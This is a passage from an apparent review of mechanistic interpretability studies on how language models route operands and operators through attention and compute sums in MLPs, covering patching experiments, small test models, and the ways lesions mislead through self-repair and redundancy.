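Replacing a whole attention output also doesn't show which token the operator came from. The last token may have attended to the plus sign directly, or to the 62, whose position had already picked up the sign. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) describes a narrower swap, which replaces only the part of the attention output that comes from chosen tokens, in that case negation words. For arithmetic, an experimenter could replace only what the equals sign receives from the plus sign with what it receives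 from a minus sign. If this had no effect but swapping the whole output changed the operation, the operator must have arrived through another token. Even the narrower swap changes both the content that attention moves and the weight it gives that content.

Baeumel and colleagues also decoded the residual stream of GPT-2 XL, an older model that solved 8% of the small additions and none of the larger ones. Its operands became top predictions after MLPs as well as after attention, unlike in GPT-NeoX-20B. The researchers suspect that good arithmetic requires a clear division of labour. The comparison can at most suggest this, because it covers only two models, which also differ greatly in size.

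They also tested GPT-NeoX-20B on three-operand problems, and it got at most 12% right. In 62% of these problems, no more than one operand ever became the top prediction, and they suggest that too little information reached the last token. But often only one operand became the top prediction in two-operand problems too, and the model still solved 79% of the larger two-operand problems, so an operand may have reached the last token even when the method fails to decode it.

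### Writing an 8 over a 3

Swapping requires an activation from another prompt. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) instead used a formula to replace a 3 with an 8 inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The problems had the form a × b + c or a + b × c, with numbers from −9 to 9.

Their method, DISCOVER, starts from the idea that a vector has to encode which numbers are present and also where they are, since 4 − 7 differs from 7 − 4. It treats each element as a filler, such as 3, in a role, such as "second number". The approximation to the model's vector is

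W (Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ and rᵢ are vectors for the filler and its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and W and b convert the sum into the model's own coordinates. McCoy and colleagues fitted these quantities so that the formula came close to the model's real activations. They then replaced the activations with the formula's output and let the model carry on. In arithmetic this cost about 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, the largest loss in the six tasks they tried.

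Because the formula is a sum, one element can be exchanged for another. If T(3) is the formula's term for a 3 in its role and T(8) the term for an 8 in the same role, the edit is

new vector = old vector − T(3) + T(8)

For −2 + 3 × −4, the model normally answers −14. After the edit, it answers −34, the correct answer for −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time, as did edits that swapped the positions of two numbers by changing their roles. The average success rate across 31 types of edit, including ones in logic, code and grammar, was 90.3%.

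The edit changes every entry of the vector by a precise amount and leaves all the weights unchanged. The operand behaves like a component of the activations that an experimenter can subtract, regardless of which neurons are active. This fits the routing account of operands well, but early neurons could still help build the component, because the formula doesn't show how the model produced the vector.

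The edit's success is also less surprising than it sounds, because editing a number's own position from the embeddings upwards is close to typing an 8 into the prompt. McCoy and colleagues edited the position of the 3 and every later position, in the input embeddings and all 24 layers. When they then edited only the positions of the elements they were changing, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less well. They conclude that a token's identity stays mostly at its own position, while information about structure spreads to other tokens. Putting an 8 at the 3's position is apparently enough, presumably because attention reads the operand from there.

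DISCOVER's treatment of the operator is ambiguous. In arithmetic, the plus and multiplication signs are fillers, but a number's role also includes the operators seen so far. For example, one role is the second digit in an expression whose only operator is a plus. If the model encodes numbers this way, the plus sign becomes part of how it represents the operand that follows. But the researchers chose these roles, and the approximation can succeed even if the roles contain more information than the model uses.

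### Operations without operands

An operand is a value, so attention could plausibly move it. For attention to move an operator in the same way, the model would need an activation that represents "add" regardless of the numbers. The early evidence for such activations came from prompts that show a few examples of a task but contain no operator.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model continues with "Yellow". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the last arrow in a middle layer, so the vector could depend on the examples but not on "Corn". They then gave the model only "Corn →" and overwrote the vector at the arrow with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and several models, this preserved 80% to 90% of the models' accuracy with the examples.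 Without the saved vector, the figure was 10% to 20%.

The saved vector could override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed each letter followed by the next letter of the alphabet, and the vector came from a task that capitalized letters, the model produced capitals 77% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model performed the vector's task 78% and 95% of the time.

In the same month, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this kind of information to individual attention heads. They averaged each GPT-J head's output over many prompts that demonstrated the same task, inserted the average into prompts with scrambled example answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer. They then took the ten heads that helped most across tasks and summed their averages to make a function vector.

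Adding this vector at layer 9 to prompts with no examples raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. Averaging over many prompts removes the details of any particular input, leaving something like an operator without operands. The effect dropped sharply when the researchers added the vector in late layers. They infer that the vector triggers later non-linear computations instead of performing the task itself. A plus sign acts the same way under the route-then-compute account.

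*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success in using function vectors to make Google's Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples, though it finds that function vectors capture much the same kind of task information as the vectors of Hendel and colleagues.

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) ran the closest arithmetic counterpart. They gave Gemma-2-9B examples of addition that were all off by one, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and asked for another sum. With 16 examples, the model added the extra 1 in 86% of cases. They then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the same heads' outputs from a prompt with correct sums. Off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and the model answered every problem as ordinary addition. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

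They also tested whether the heads could add 1 in a prompt with no addition in it. Given "2=2" followed by "3=", the model would normally answer 3, but adding the heads' outputs shifted it towards 4. One head promoted the number one above the input, another promoted all larger digits, and others suppressed the input itself or the number below it. The heads amounted to adding 1 only when combined, and the full pattern required three weaker heads as well as the original six.

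Attention can move an arithmetic operation from one part of a prompt to another. This may not apply to prompts like "7 + 5 =", where the plus sign gives the operation directly and the model doesn't have to infer it from examples. In Llama-2-7B, the heads that Ye and colleagues identified were in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues identified were all before layer 20, so even operations inferred from examples aren't all moved by the same heads.

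An experiment that claims a head carries an operation must also control for the particular numbers or words in the source prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a source prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and separately patches an equal number of random heads. In arithmetic, one could patch a head's output from "31 + 46 =" into "7 − 5 =". If the answer changed from 2 to 12, the head must have supplied the addition without changing the operands, because neither 31 and 46 nor their sum would lead to 12.

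### Four kinds of evidence about a head

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether heads that look important for a calculation can pass a test of this kind. The study used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and five families of problems covering arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

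Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence. A head is necessary if removing it harms performance. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the head's output. Damage is reversible if restoring the head's original output in the same prompt repairs it. Transfer is a stricter test, because the head's output from one prompt, inserted into another, has to change the operation that the model performs there. The table shows the results for clock times in Qwen, in nats (units of natural-log probability). A loss of 1.875 nats makes the right answer about 6.5 times less likely.

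| Evidence | Experiment | Result for clock times in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Zero the five selected heads at every position | The right answer loses 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 in any other family |
| Decodability | Train a probe on the selected heads' outputs | The probe identifies the problem family 77% to 91% of the time across Qwen's head sets |
| Same-prompt repair | Restore the leading head's original output after zeroing it | Restoring it at the prompt positions repairs 82% of the damage; at the answer positions, 6% |
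| Transfer | Move the leading head's output from a time addition into a time subtraction | The addition's answer gains 1.209 nats, but the control gains 1.338 |

The repair results suggest that the head acts while the model processes the question, which is when one would expect it to identify the operation. The swap raised the imported answer by 1.209 nats, making it more than three times as likely. The gain was slightly larger in the control, where both prompts required the same computation and there was no new operation to import. Without the control, the result might have been mistaken for a transfer of addition. Quirke concludes that the swap moved broad information about the source prompt, not addition in particular.

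The head's location supports this reading. It is in the first layer, where heads read only the token embeddings. Its output may well include the word that asks for addition, but it can't include anything the model works out about the problem in later layers.

Quirke's main results include seven more heads or sets of heads whose damage was at least 70% reversible from the prompt positions. None of them transferred an operation. In five cases, the source answer became less likely or barely more likely, with changes between −0.21 and +0.001 nats. In the other two, both involving comparisons in Mistral, the controls changed the scores about as much as the real swaps did.

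Two further experiments tested the residual stream rather than single heads. In Qwen, Quirke fitted a direction that separated addition from subtraction inside problems such as (a + b) × c, and a probe could easily read the operation along it. But adding this direction while the model generated its answer never switched the operation in 32 attempts each way. With that many attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 10.9%. The result was the same for problems of the form (a + b) + c. In the multiplication problems, the intervention barely affected the model's output when switching one of the two ways, so little can be concluded from that failure.

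### What the failed transfers leave open

Quirke doesn't claim that no portable operator exists. The transfer test with all its controls covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem family, and coverage is especially thin for ordinary arithmetic. The most important arithmetic head in Qwen, head 12 in layer 23, has no transfer score because it mattered almost entirely at the answer positions, which made it a poor candidate for carrying an operator.

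Quirke's method of choosing heads may also have made it harder to find one that carries the operation, "add" as opposed to "subtract". Quirke searched for heads whose removal harmed one family of problems more than the others. A head that carries the operation might matter for arithmetic, dates and clock times alike, so it would score poorly. A head that matters only for clock times is more likely to help the model read times, whether it has to add or subtract.

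Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a portable operation when one was known to exist. In Qwen, a function vector raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The same vector had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite comparison. Quirke then trained three copies of a tiny transformer to add and subtract modulo 10. One copy developed a compact signal for the operation in its residual stream, and adding the opposite signal raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%. With random changes of the same size, the rate was at most 33%. The other two copies solved the problems perfectly without forming a strong signal of this kind.

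These checks used residual-stream vectors, but the main failures came from swapping attention head outputs. No equivalent check shows that the test would detect an operator carried by a head in a full-sized model when the prompt already contains a competing operator.

Whether a swap transfers the new operator probably depends heavily on how much of the old one it leaves behind. When Hendel and colleagues made a new task override the examples in the prompt, they replaced the whole vector at the last token, which removed any information about the old task already present at that position. Ye and colleagues replaced six heads at once. If several heads each deliver part of the information about the plus sign, replacing only one leaves most of the original operation in place, and the transfer should fail.

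The head in layer 2 of Llama-3-8B that attends from the equals sign to the operator, and matters for all four operations, may be a better candidate for the test. An experimenter could replace its output on "7 + 5 =" with its output on "31 − 16 =" and see whether the answer changes from 12 to 2, first swapping that head alone and then together with any others that attend to the operator. If swapping them all still failed, information about the operator might be reaching the last token through the second operand's position, already combined with the number there.

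## Small models whose computation can be checked

In an 8-billion-parameter model, information about the plus sign may reach the equals sign by a route that experimenters didn't think to block. A small model has fewer routes, and its designers can remove some of them before training. They can then list every path from an operand to the answer, or choose in advance which part does the calculation, and check whether an experiment's conclusion is correct.

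### Addition with one head per layer

The model in *Assign and Add* is a transformer with two layers, one attention head in each, and a single MLP of 512 neurons at the end of the second layer. It adds modulo 59, so 40 + 30 is 11. An operand can be a number or a variable whose value appears earlier in the prompt. For example, "c 1 f 17 a 42 + f 19 =" means that c is 1, f is 17 and a is 42, and asks for f + 19, which is 36. (The plus sign comes before the operands.)

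The only MLP comes after the last attention step, so neurons can affect the answer only at the equals sign. The design therefore rules out neurons that hold an operand at the operand's own position.

The calculation begins with matching. In the first layer, the 17 attends to the f just before it, and the equals sign attends to the two operands, f and 19. The 17 and the equals sign now both carry a mark for f. In the second layer, attention scores are highest between positions with the same mark, so the equals sign attends to the 17 as well as the 19. Apart from a scale factor, the head then adds

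W_O W_V e₁₇ + W_O W_V e₁₉

to the equals sign, where e₁₇ and e₁₉ are the embeddings of the two numbers.

The researchers checked this in several ways. The vector entering the MLP pointed in almost the same direction as this sum, and the match was much worse when they shuffled the operands. Problems with the same numbers, such as "b 3 + b 4 =" and "+ 3 4 =", produced nearly the same vector, so the MLP does the same job whether or not the prompt uses a variable. Finally, they kept only the second head's linear transform, the MLP and the output layer, and fed in each pair of numbers directly. This fragment got all but two of the 3,481 possible sums right (99.94%). Training had left out about 30% of the pairs, so the model could not have memorised them all.

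The answer became readable only after the MLP, although the vector entering it already held everything needed to compute it. Each neuron receives one wave for each operand:

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β)

where n and m are the operands and k, α and β are fixed for the neuron. This is still one term per operand, and the neuron has to combine them non-linearly. In an idealised MLP that the researchers use for their theory, the neurons square their inputs. For 7 + 5, the candidate 12 then gets a score of 2, while 14 and 10, the doubles of the two operands, get 1 each and all other numbers get 0.

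Late in training, the model could add numbers but failed whenever the variable b was the second operand, an arrangement absent from its training data. At the equals sign, the model attended too weakly to b to retrieve its value. The failures disappeared once attention to b improved. The fault was in the attention weights, although the wrong answers alone might have suggested that neurons for b were missing.

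This small model fits the route-then-compute account very closely. But it provides no evidence about how a model chooses an operator, because every problem is an addition. The detailed analysis also comes from one training run, though a second run showed a similar late failure with a different variable.

### A readable value that the model did not use

In a task with more steps, there are more candidates for what attention might move. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to convert numbers between bases, one digit at a time. The prompt gives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, counting from 0 on the right. The answer is

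⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. If N is 100, B is 16 and D is 1, then B^D is 16 and 100/16 is 6.25, which rounds down to 6. Dividing 6 by 16 leaves a remainder of 6, so the answer is 6. With D at 0, the answer is 4. Three 10-layer models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that they had not seen in training.

A model might follow the formula by calculating B^D, then the quotient N/B^D, and then the digit. Linear probes at the position of D made this look plausible. They predicted B^D almost perfectly and accounted for 96% of the variation in the quotient. A linear combination of the raw inputs accounted for only 25% of the variation in B^D and 50% of the variation in the quotient.

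Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions took from the position of D. Blocking that link in every layer cut accuracy to 32%. The early layers mattered most. Blocking layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%, but blocking only layers 4 to 9 left it at 99.75%.

To identify what the link carried, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions read there with those from another prompt. (Keys help set the attention weights, and attention moves the values.) Suppose the original prompt has N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, and the other differs only in that N = 200. If the link carried the quotient, the swap would replace 6.25 with 12.5 and change the answer from 6 to 12. In the experiment, swaps between prompts that differed only in N, or only in B, never changed the answer. When the prompts differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The link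 therefore carried D, even though the quotient could be decoded with a probe at the same position.

The training data may explain why. Darade and Thorat trained the models with N, B and D in every possible order. When D came first, its position could not contain information about the other two, so the model could not have calculated the quotient there. A model trained only with D last might have learned to use the quotient. The probes also did fairly well on untrained networks, which suggests that some of what they detected came from the architecture and the form of the task.

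A further search looked for a small set of attention links sufficient for the task. Working backwards from the output, it kept a link between two positions only if blocking it reduced accuracy by more than a set amount. The final set contained 28% of the possible links, or 20% when each layer counts separately, and the models still solved 93.4% of problems with all other links blocked. Of the 18 links found in at least one of the three models, 17 appeared in all three. N, B and D took mostly separate routes and came together only at the output positions. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the model combines them there, so their study supports the routing half of the route-then-compute account but does not establish the role of neurons.

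Models use some of the intermediate values that probes can read. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) trained five 6-layer transformers on problems whose first step was to compute x + z or x − z modulo 23. The prompt never stated the result, which the model needed eight tokens later. At the semicolon after z, Merin replaced the part of the activations that represented this value. In all five models, this changed the answer as predicted 60 to 98 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did. Probes could also read the value at the filler tokens that followed, but the models didn't use it there.

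### Relay and recombination

When a link is known to matter, either its sender or its receiver could be doing the calculation. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) distinguish relay, where the sender computes the answer and the receiver only forwards it, from recombination, where the receiver computes the answer by combining an input from the sender with information of its own. For "7 + 5 =", a position that sends the finished 12 would be relay, while a head that brings the 7 to neurons that add it to the 5 would be part of recombination.

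He and Wu were studying global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that emphasises broadcasting information to many specialised processes. Their test doesn't depend on the theory. They built a language model called AFGW, with 6.9 million parameters and four modules that can communicate only through a shared channel. One module reads records of who holds each object, another reads records of where each person is, and the other two have no records.

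For each answer token, the modules go through four rounds. In each round, they look up records, write messages and receive a weighted mixture of all the messages, which can affect what they look up next. The output layer cannot read the channel directly. To answer "Where is the football?", the module with the locations has to get the name of the person holding the football from the channel.

Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, the donor, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The experimenter runs the model on the first input but replaces the message about who holds the football with the corresponding message from the donor. This transplant has three possible outcomes:

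| What the receiver does with the message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it and uses the original holder, Jeff | Room |
| Relays the donor's finished answer | Kitchen |
| Learns that Bill has the football and looks Bill up in its own records | Hospital |

He and Wu call the last of these the hybrid answer because it combines the holder from one input with the locations from the other. An ordinary patching experiment would often use a donor that differs only in who holds the football. Bill would then be in the hospital in both inputs, so relay and recombination would both predict "hospital". He and Wu used only test cases in which the three answers differed, and selected them from the records alone, before seeing any outputs.

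### Checking the test on known computations

To check whether the test gives correct results, He and Wu built four small networks whose design determined where the computation could happen. In the two relay networks, the receiver, which produced the answer, got only a short message from the sender, so the sender had to compute the answer. In the two recombination networks, the sender supplied information about the person, and the receiver had to look up the location. All four networks answered every question correctly and did badly when the researchers cut the channel. The transplant produced the donor's answer in all 1,024 cases for each relay network and the hybrid answer in all 1,024 for each recombination network.

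The same architecture can also learn either method. He and Wu trained two versions of AFGW in which the sender could read both sets of records. In one, they randomised the receiver's relevant records during training, so that only the sender could work out the answer. Both models got at least 511 of 512 new questions right, and both failed without the channel. An ordinary patch changed both models' answers to the donor's in all 512 cases. After the three-answer transplant, the model trained with randomised records gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other gave the hybrid answer in all 512. Randomising the records in a quarter of the training examples was enough to make four other models mostly relay.

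The remaining outcome, ignoring the message, occurred in another model with a shared channel. One module in this model could read all the records. The model answered every question correctly, and swapping the broadcast message changed none of 2,048 outputs.

In the four main AFGW models, the sender and receiver each had only their own records, and the models correctly answered 98% of new questions that required both sets. Turning off the channel lowered that accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on questions that needed only one set by at most 2.3 points. The models clearly recombine information, since transplanting a single message produced the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2%), compared with 0.4% without a transplant. The donor's answer appeared in 1.0% of cases.

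Cutting the channel also stopped the models from making good use of the information they still had. They scored 21% to 27%, while the best possible guesses from the receiver's own records would have scored 46% to 53%, so the missing information explains only part of the drop.

### How the message changes the answer

AFGW's modules look up records with queries, much as attention heads do. A message about Bill could change which record the receiver looks up, or it could enter the receiver's internal state and affect the answer directly. He and Wu separated these two possibilities by intervening on the receiver's final queries in two ways.

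In the restoration test, they left the donor's message in place but put back the queries from the original run. The original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the change in queries was necessary for the transplant's effect. In the installation test, they left the original message in place but inserted the queries that the donor's message had produced. This reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the new queries were also sufficient.

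Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93% to 97% of the transplant's effect intact. Installing queries from another donor, in which a third person, Cara, was given the football, produced Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases. The message works by selecting whose record the receiver reads.

Several modules can also use the same message. In a variant with separate modules for people's locations, colours and access rights, a single transplanted message made all three give their own hybrid answers in 84% of cases. The three never all copied the donor's answers at once. Many groups of neurons could similarly use the same operand in different ways.

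### A channel that zeroing misses

AFGW's channel is normally the only route between modules, so a lesion is easy to interpret. He and Wu therefore added a second route between the two modules with records, and trained two models with the main channel set to zero in half the examples. The table shows how many of 512 questions each model then answered correctly.

| Intervention | First model | Second model |
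|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Set the main channel to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Set the second route to zero | 363 | 366 |
| Set both to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Replace the main channel's messages with those from another input | 268 | 279 |

The models used the main channel, although zeroing either route alone barely reduced their performance. Transplanting one message in that channel moved 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

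Replacing the messages did far more damage than zeroing them because the models' training had included empty channels but not misleading ones. Pretrained models can also compensate for lesions, even though they weren't trained with those particular lesions.

Restoring the receiver's queries almost always reversed the transplant, whichever route it went through. The intervention therefore shows where the moved information takes effect, but not which route carried it there.

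### The test in a pretrained model

He and Wu also tried the test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model first answered a question about ownership with a name. A second request gave a list of names and locker codes and asked for the code of the person just named. After an early layer, the researchers replaced the vector at the name with the vector for a different name from a donor conversation. If the model recombined, it would look up the donor name's code in the original list.

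Hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128, while answers giving the donor's own code rose only from 5 to 11. As an equivalent of the query tests, He and Wu restored or installed the attention weights at the answer position in layers 20 to 27. Both tests succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant had changed, compared with 2 of 72 for random weights that differed by the same amount. So the moved name changed the answer mainly by changing where the model attended.

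The effect was weaker than in AFGW, partly because the model had other ways to find the name. Replacing the keys and values at the name with averages in every layer only reduced the number of correct answers from 100 to 69. He and Wu also knew exactly where the name was, because the model had written it. The first operand in "7 + 5 =" is just as easy to locate, but information about the operator may be spread over several positions.

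### A proposal for operands and operators

He and Wu did not test arithmetic, so the following adaptation of their design is a proposal. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped attention outputs between 78 + 62 and 78 + 93, the expected answer would have been 171 whether the swap moved the operand 93 or the finished result.

The closest precedent is Merin's work on Qwen2.5-7B, which used pairs of two-step problems with the same answer. For example, one problem might have a = 1 + b and b = 3 + 2, and the other a = 2 + b and b = 3 + 1, so a is 6 in both. Moving only the second problem's b, which is 4, into the first would give 1 + 4 = 5, which answers neither problem. Merin replaced all activations at the five tokens between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. This produced the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, while replacing the activations at the operand that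 differed produced it in 88% to 90%. The model was evidently still reading the operands from their own positions.

Matching answers hide a finished result, as in the fixed-result control, so Merin repeated the test with problems that had different answers. Replacing the five tokens then produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases. A test for arithmetic should therefore make every possibility visible at once. One way is to transplant activations from "48 + 31 =" into a run on "60 − 25 =", where both operands and the operator differ:

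| What the transplant moves | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 60 − 25 = 35 |
| The first operand | 48 − 25 = 23 |
| The second operand | 60 − 31 = 29 |
| The operator | 60 + 25 = 85 |
| Both operands | 48 − 31 = 17 |
| The first operand and the operator | 48 + 25 = 73 |
| The second operand and the operator | 60 + 31 = 91 |
| The finished result, or all three inputs | 48 + 31 = 79 |

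An experimenter could start with the heads in Llama-3-8B that attend to the operands and the operator, moving their outputs separately and then in groups. An answer of 79 would still be ambiguous, but the timing of the swap could help resolve it. The main heads fetch the second operand in layer 15 and the first in layer 16. Copying the last token's whole vector after layer 15 but before layer 16 should therefore bring over the 31, and layer 16 should then fetch the 60 from the original prompt. An answer of 91 would suggest that the plus sign had already arrived before the swap, and an answer of 29 would suggest that it had not.

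Restoration and installation could then connect the operands to particular neurons. Suppose a head's output from "3 + 6 =", inserted into "7 + 5 =", replaces the 7 with a 3 and changes the answer from 12 to 8. For restoration, the experimenter would leave the 3 in place but hold the adding neurons at their original activations. For installation, they would leave the head's output unchanged but give the neurons the activations that the 3 had caused. If restoration gave 12 and installation gave 8, the moved operand must have acted through those neurons. The best evidence for such heads and the best evidence for such neurons come from different versions of Llama 3, so the experimenter would need to find both in the same model.

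The test should use random changes of the same size as a control, and it should first pass on a model whose workings are known. The model from *Assign and Add* would work for testing operands, since replacing one of the two terms that enter its MLP should give the hybrid sum. Testing the operator would require a small model that can both add and subtract.

### What small models cannot show

Small models can show whether a test works, but how they divide computation between attention and the MLP may be specific to their design. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers, changing only the type of MLP. Removing an ordinary MLP after training left 11.9% of the answer's digits correct, about what guessing would give. Removing a mixture of experts, which splits the MLP into four parts and uses one for each token,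 left 44.3% correct. The two models had about the same number of parameters, and both were perfect when intact. Attention had learned to do more of the computation when fewer neurons were available for each token.

They also found that gated neurons, which multiply two values together and are used in Llama models, spread the patterns for modular addition across many neurons, so single neurons looked less informative. But the 28 adding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are each easy to interpret, so the small-model result may not carry over directly to larger models.

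*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads developed similarly across models and random seeds, but their position in the network varied more. Studying a small model might therefore let researchers correctly predict that a larger one has heads for fetching operands, but not which layers they are in.

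Researchers also can't use a model trained only to add to test whether neurons are specific to addition, because it has no other abilities to lose. Testing that part of the stored account requires a model that also subtracts, recalls facts and writes sentences, but researchers can't list all the routes in such a model.

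## When a lesion misleads

Lesions can mislead in both directions, and a surprising result is hard to check in a full-sized model. Deleting neurons that matter may leave the answer unchanged, which would look like evidence for the routing account. Deletion may also ruin the answer when the neurons stored nothing specific, which would look like evidence for the stored account.

### How a model compensates

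One reason a lesion can understate a component's role is self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the missing component. To measure self-repair, researchers compare the component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the right answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The total effect is how far that logit falls when an experimenter removes the component and lets all later layers recompute their outputs. Without self-repair, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because later components also lose the input they would have used.

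McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite for most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. In one example, replacing the output of the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute far more to the right answer, a compensation they named the Hydra effect.

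The late MLPs responded too. In the intact model they often lowered the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less once attention stopped promoting that answer. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a lesion there shows only about 30% of the layer's contribution. At layer 23 of 32, this compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. The model's developers trained it without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so it had not been trained to work with missing parts.

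In a follow-up, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and tested the models on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. It appeared in the later layers of several model families, but it varied greatly between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

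Some of this repair happens without any later head or neuron changing its output. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a scale S proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, because components often push in similar directions. The new scale S′ is then smaller, and dividing by it amplifies everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

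Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of it. If S/S′ is 1.02, the lesion changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. If S/S′ is 1.06, the change is 0.6 − 0.53 = +0.07, and the lesion appears to help. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as rough.

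The other mechanism, anti-erasure, does involve neurons. Some neurons in later MLPs partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. If the head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons subtract 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neurons have nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. A layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron in the final MLP made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of the head under study. But different neurons make the repair on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens, so an experimenter can't prevent the repair by deleting a fixed set of neurons.

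Rushing and Nanda removed heads, so their percentages don't carry over to neuron lesions. But removing any vector that had lengthened the final one, whether from a head or a neuron, should cause the same rescaling.

### Copies and thinly spread content

Even without compensation, a lesion can also have no effect if the model already had a spare, as He and Wu's two-channel models did. Larger models may have more spare capacity. In models with about a billion parameters, Roll and colleagues produced many aphasia-like symptoms by zeroing weights in a single layer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they detected none after damaging any single layer. When they damaged several layers at once, zeroing a quarter of the feed-forward gate weights led to repetition loops in 41% of responses, compared with about 2% for the attention keys. An experimenter who had tested only single layers would have concluded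 that none of these weights mattered. The result doesn't show whether the other layers held copies or adjusted after the damage.

Content can also be spread so thinly that no small set of neurons holds much of it. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.005 to the logit of "12", for a total of 5. Deleting 20 of them removes only 0.1, which might not change any answers, while deleting all 1,000 would probably ruin the sum. The final MLP of GPT-2 Small may work like this. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) could give a readable role to 27 of its 3,072 neurons. The remaining 3,040 or so adjust the model's predictions together, and Balogh could not interpret them individually.

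### Choosing the wrong neurons

Even if a small set of neurons performs most of a computation, an experimenter who selects neurons by a reasonable criterion, such as the size of their output, can miss it. In the layer Balogh studied, a group of five neurons produced 54% of the output by size on about 11% of tokens, mostly ones that were hard to predict. Zeroing all five raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 0.2%. A group of ten neurons produced 23% of the output, but zeroing them raised perplexity by 1.3%.

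Selecting neurons by correlation would have done no better. One neuron in the group of five reliably indicated which tokens were getting this treatment, but zeroing it alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Balogh compares it to a vote counter, whose removal doesn't change the result of an election.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, tested selection methods on neurons whose importance was already known, including the adding neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's own method learns a score sᵢ for every neuron. At each training step it draws a random number k and gives neuron i the weight

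σ(sᵢ + c)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is set so that the weights add up to k. A neuron with a weight near 1 keeps its activation, while one with a weight near 0 gets its activation from another prompt. The method then adjusts the scores so that the original answer survives. Because k keeps changing, the scores have to work for sets of every size, with each smaller set nested inside the larger ones like Russian dolls.

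The researchers checked how highly each method ranked the known neurons for addition and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Integrated gradients, an older method, adds up how sensitive the answer is to a neuron as the input shifts gradually from one prompt to another. The new method ranked the known neurons very highly, at least as well as integrated gradients, but only with the right training settings. It did no better than chance when a small constant in its optimiser was 10⁻⁸, the usual default, instead of 10⁻². Two other methods that learn which neurons to keep also did no better than chance.

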